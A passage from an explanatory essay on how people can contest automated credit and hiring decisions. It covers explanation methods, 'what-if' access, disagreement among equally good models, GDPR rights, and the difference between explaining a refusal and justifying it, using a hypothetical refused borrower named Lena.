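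These people had a list of records and a helper, which is more than most refused applicants have. An explanation could do part of the helper's work by showing which record to look at first. Lena's letter, for example, shows that she lost 15 points for the late payment and gives its date.

She would also benefit from trying out corrections. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, propose "what-if" access, which lets a person run the model on a limited number of altered inputs. Lena could enter zero late payments and see 55. For a model with a thousand trees, this would be far more useful than a list of weights, because the answers come from the model itself. The limit is presumably meant to stop competitors from copying the model.

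### Contesting the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Someone seeking recourse accepts that the decision was right and wants to change her situation, while someone contesting it thinks it was wrong and wants evidence to overturn it. Freiesleben and colleagues judge whether a decision was wrong by the lender's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing Lena was a mistake if she would have repaid. It was also a mistake, in a weaker sense, if her true risk given the data was within the limit the bank had set.

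They argue that common explanation methods can't establish either kind of mistake. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised Lena's chances. She might take this to the bank as proof that the model is broken. But even if she is right that a larger loan shouldn't help, the result only proves that the model is wrong for somebody with data close to hers. Most models make such errors, and the decision to refuse Lena could still be right. They prove similar results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that looks for conditions sufficient to determine the model's decision.

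They then describe three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal.

| Evidence | Example | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The late payment belongs to someone with the same name | Lena, once she sees the record |
| Conflicting models | Other models, just as good, would have accepted her | The bank, if it trains them |
| New facts | A signed contract for a better-paid job | Lena |

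The second kind needs some arithmetic. A bank can train many models on the same past loans in the same way, varying only choices that make no model better than another, such as the random starting point. Suppose it trains 100, of which 70 refuse Lena and 30 accept her. If her data really warrant a loan, 70 of the models are wrong about her. If they don't, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% misjudge her. In general, if her data are correct,

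chance that a randomly chosen model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of (share that accept, share that refuse)

The bound doesn't show which group is wrong, and the bank could reply that the 70 are more likely to be right. A 70–30 split is therefore a better reason to have a person review the file than to grant the loan. At 50–50, the refusal depends on little more than the random starting point and would be much harder for the bank to defend.

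Freiesleben and colleagues say the GDPR arguably already entitles people to all this evidence. That is easiest to accept for new facts, since Article 22(3) lets people give their point of view. It is hard to accept for conflicting models, which a bank would have to train specially. Their argument also assumes that the bank wants to correct its mistakes, though they acknowledge that its interests often conflict with the applicant's. A bank that has refused one good borrower loses little by leaving the decision as it is.

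An appeal also depends on the person who hears it, and explanations may not help that person much. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl showed people an AI's recommendations and asked them to guess occupations from short biographies. Highlighting the words behind a recommendation changed how fair people thought it was and how they relied on it, but did not help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. A recruiter who reviews Marcus's rejection with similar highlighting could make the same mistakes.

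### Changing the result next time

Most research on recourse assumes that people are more willing to make small changes. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima tested this with 362 participants in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024). Participants' acceptance of a suggestion did not correlate with the size of the change. Their willingness to act on it was highest for the smallest changes and otherwise about the same.

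This gives a bank another reason to offer Lena several options instead of only the nearest one. But the participants only said what they would do. To know whether such advice works, researchers would have to follow refused borrowers for a year or two and compare those who received it with those who did not.

### Whether individual explanations are the wrong remedy

Edwards and Veale argue in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", because most people lack the time, money and expertise to use information about an algorithm. The right could become as ineffective as consent notices, which people click through without reading. Edwards and Veale prefer duties that apply whether or not anybody asks, such as impact assessments, certification and building data protection into systems from the start.

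They also argued that harm often falls on groups, and that an explanation given to one person may not reveal it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that used a program to sort applications in the 1980s. The program had learned from earlier human decisions and marked down women and people with an immigrant background. A rejected applicant with a perfect explanation would have learned how the program had treated her own form, but not how women fared as a group, because that required comparing many applicants.

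The audits support the point about burden. A right that takes months of emails to exercise will mostly benefit people who are unusually persistent or have help.

The usual reply is that individual rights work alongside audits and regulators. In *Binary Governance* (2019), Kaminski argues that the GDPR combines individual rights with systemic oversight and that each needs the other. The cases support her, as when OQ's single complaint led to the SCHUFA ruling, which affects credit bureaus across the EU. An auditor also couldn't replace Lena, since she may be the only one who can tell that the late payment on her file belongs to somebody else.

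Metikoš points out that data protection authorities already have more work than they can handle, so a company can use their review of its trade secrets to delay an explanation. Edwards and Veale were probably right that explanations do little against harm to groups, but their argument is less convincing for errors in one person's data.

### Explaining a decision and justifying it

Suppose the bank accepts that the late payment was an error and deletes it, which raises Lena's score from 40 to 55. But the bank has just adopted a new scorecard that takes off 10 points for living in a district where many borrowers have defaulted. Lena lives in such a district, so she scores 45 and the bank refuses her again. It writes to her that she lost 10 points because of her district and would otherwise have got the loan.

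The letter describes the calculation truthfully, Lena understands it, and her data are correct. She also knows she could change the result by moving house. But the letter gives her no reason why her neighbours' debts should count against her.

The three kinds of evidence give Lena little help here. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside challenges to the lender's principles, and a bank that is willing to judge people by their district has followed its principles correctly. Lena could offer new facts about her finances, but the 10 points would still count against her.

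Górski's paper argues that explanation methods describe how a system reached a result, whereas a person who wants to contest the result needs a justification, meaning reasons why it is acceptable. Parties to a court case expect this kind of justification from a judgment. They expect facts, legal rules and an argument connecting them, not a report of what went through the judge's mind. A judge who relies on an expert also can't just write that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should be held to the same standard.

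EU law gives Lena some support. Górski quotes Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires lenders to use relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information on the consumer's income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". A district's default rate describes other people's circumstances, so she has a good argument that the bank should not use it. Under the 2018 guidelines on the GDPR, the bank should also tell her why it considers each category of data pertinent. The bank will answer that people in her district default more often. That explains why the algorithm picked the criterion, but a court could still find it disproportionate.

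She might also argue that the district stands in for ethnic origin. She would need figures on other applicants to show this, and her letter doesn't contain them, so an equality body or a regulator would have to collect them. If the district did not correlate with any protected characteristic, most discrimination law would not apply. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that such criteria can still be unfair, for instance when they reinforce social inequality.

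A bank can write a persuasive justification that has nothing to do with its model. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, but concedes that they sometimes present false information as fact. The paper also dismisses numerical weights as useless to consumers, which seems wrong in this case. The 10 points show Lena that the district decided the outcome. Without them, the bank could cite her modest income as the reason for the refusal, and she would argue about her income in her appeal instead of the district.

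With both, she can take her objection to the employee who reviews the refusal. But if that employee can correct a wrong figure and must still apply the district rule, the review is a formality on the only point in dispute.
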